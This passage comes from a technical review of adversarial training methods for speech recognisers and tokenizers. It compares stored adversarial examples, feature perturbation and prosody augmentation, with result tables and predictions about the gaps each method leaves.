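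Its weakness is that failures become harder to find as the model improves. Ten tries find a failure 65% of the time if the model fails on 10% of versions, but only about 10% of the time if it fails on 1%.

### Examples prepared in advance

A developer could also run a slow attack once and store the results. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* tries this with additive noise. The researchers made adversarial versions of 2,000 LibriSpeech recordings and fine-tuned their speech tokenizer on them. They scored, out of 100, how well a small language model could recognise spoken commands from the tokenizer's output.

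| Tokenizer | Clean speech | Random noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToken, an existing tokenizer | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| New tokenizer, trained on random noise | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| The same, fine-tuned on stored attacks | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

Fine-tuning recovered about half of the performance the new tokenizer had lost to the attack, with almost no loss on clean speech. But the training and test attacks used the same method and were made on the same set of other speech models. No test used an attack made on the fine-tuned tokenizer itself.

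Making 2,000 SMACK examples would take about 11 days on one card, which is feasible for many companies. But the examples would become less useful as training changed the model's weights. Similarly, in the TransferBreaker experiments, training only on noise made with the fixed public model gave poor protection against an attacker who trained a surrogate.

### Perturbing features or penalising differences

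Qi and colleagues perturbed a model's internal features, which avoids the need for a speech generator. But it is hard to know which perturbations correspond to a change in delivery, and a real change of rhythm may alter the features much more than the training perturbations do.

TransferBreaker's penalty, which pulls the features of an altered recording towards those of the clean one, seems easier to adapt. It would work for pitch changes that don't affect timing. When the speaking rate changes, the two sets of features no longer match frame by frame, so the developer would first have to align them, for instance by word. At 50 frames per second, a ten-second recording has 500 frames, and a version that lasts 25% longer has 625.

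*Adversarial Data Augmentation for Robust Speaker Verification* (2024) uses "adversarial" in its other sense, which is training a model against a second classifier. The classifier is trained to identify the kind of noise the researchers added to a recording, and the speaker model learns features that make the classifier fail. A developer could use kinds of prosody instead of noise, but the method doesn't search for harmful changes. It too could discard evidence of who is speaking.

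### Attributes left out of training

Training on one type of change often does little to help a model handle another, even without an attacker. When Pizzi and colleagues trained a recogniser with speed changes alone, its WER on noisy speech rose from 19.5% to 20.0%, whereas adding noise and echo lowered it. Speed changes alone also gave little protection against targeted noise attacks, which still succeeded 86% to 100% of the time across the four designs. *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation* found that emotion recognisers trained on some kinds of noise still did worse on a kind absent from their training.

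The table gives untested predictions of how each method would protect a recogniser.

| Training | Most likely to help with | Likely gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Random pitch and speed | ordinary high, low, fast and slow speech | a determined search for the worst version |
| Worst of ten random versions | attackers limited to a few tries | rare failures, and changes to single syllables |
| Stored prosody attacks | reuse of the same attack | new attacks made on the trained model |
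| Perturbed features | changes that affect the features in a similar way | large changes of timing |
| Gradient attack on prosody | searches within the same limits | additive noise, other generators, new attributes |

Even the most demanding method would leave gaps. A generator that controls only pitch, loudness and timing cannot produce the echo of a large room or a different accent, which also changes vowels and consonants. A developer could measure these gaps by leaving one attribute out of training, for example by training on pitch and rate and then running a new attack that changes only the accent.
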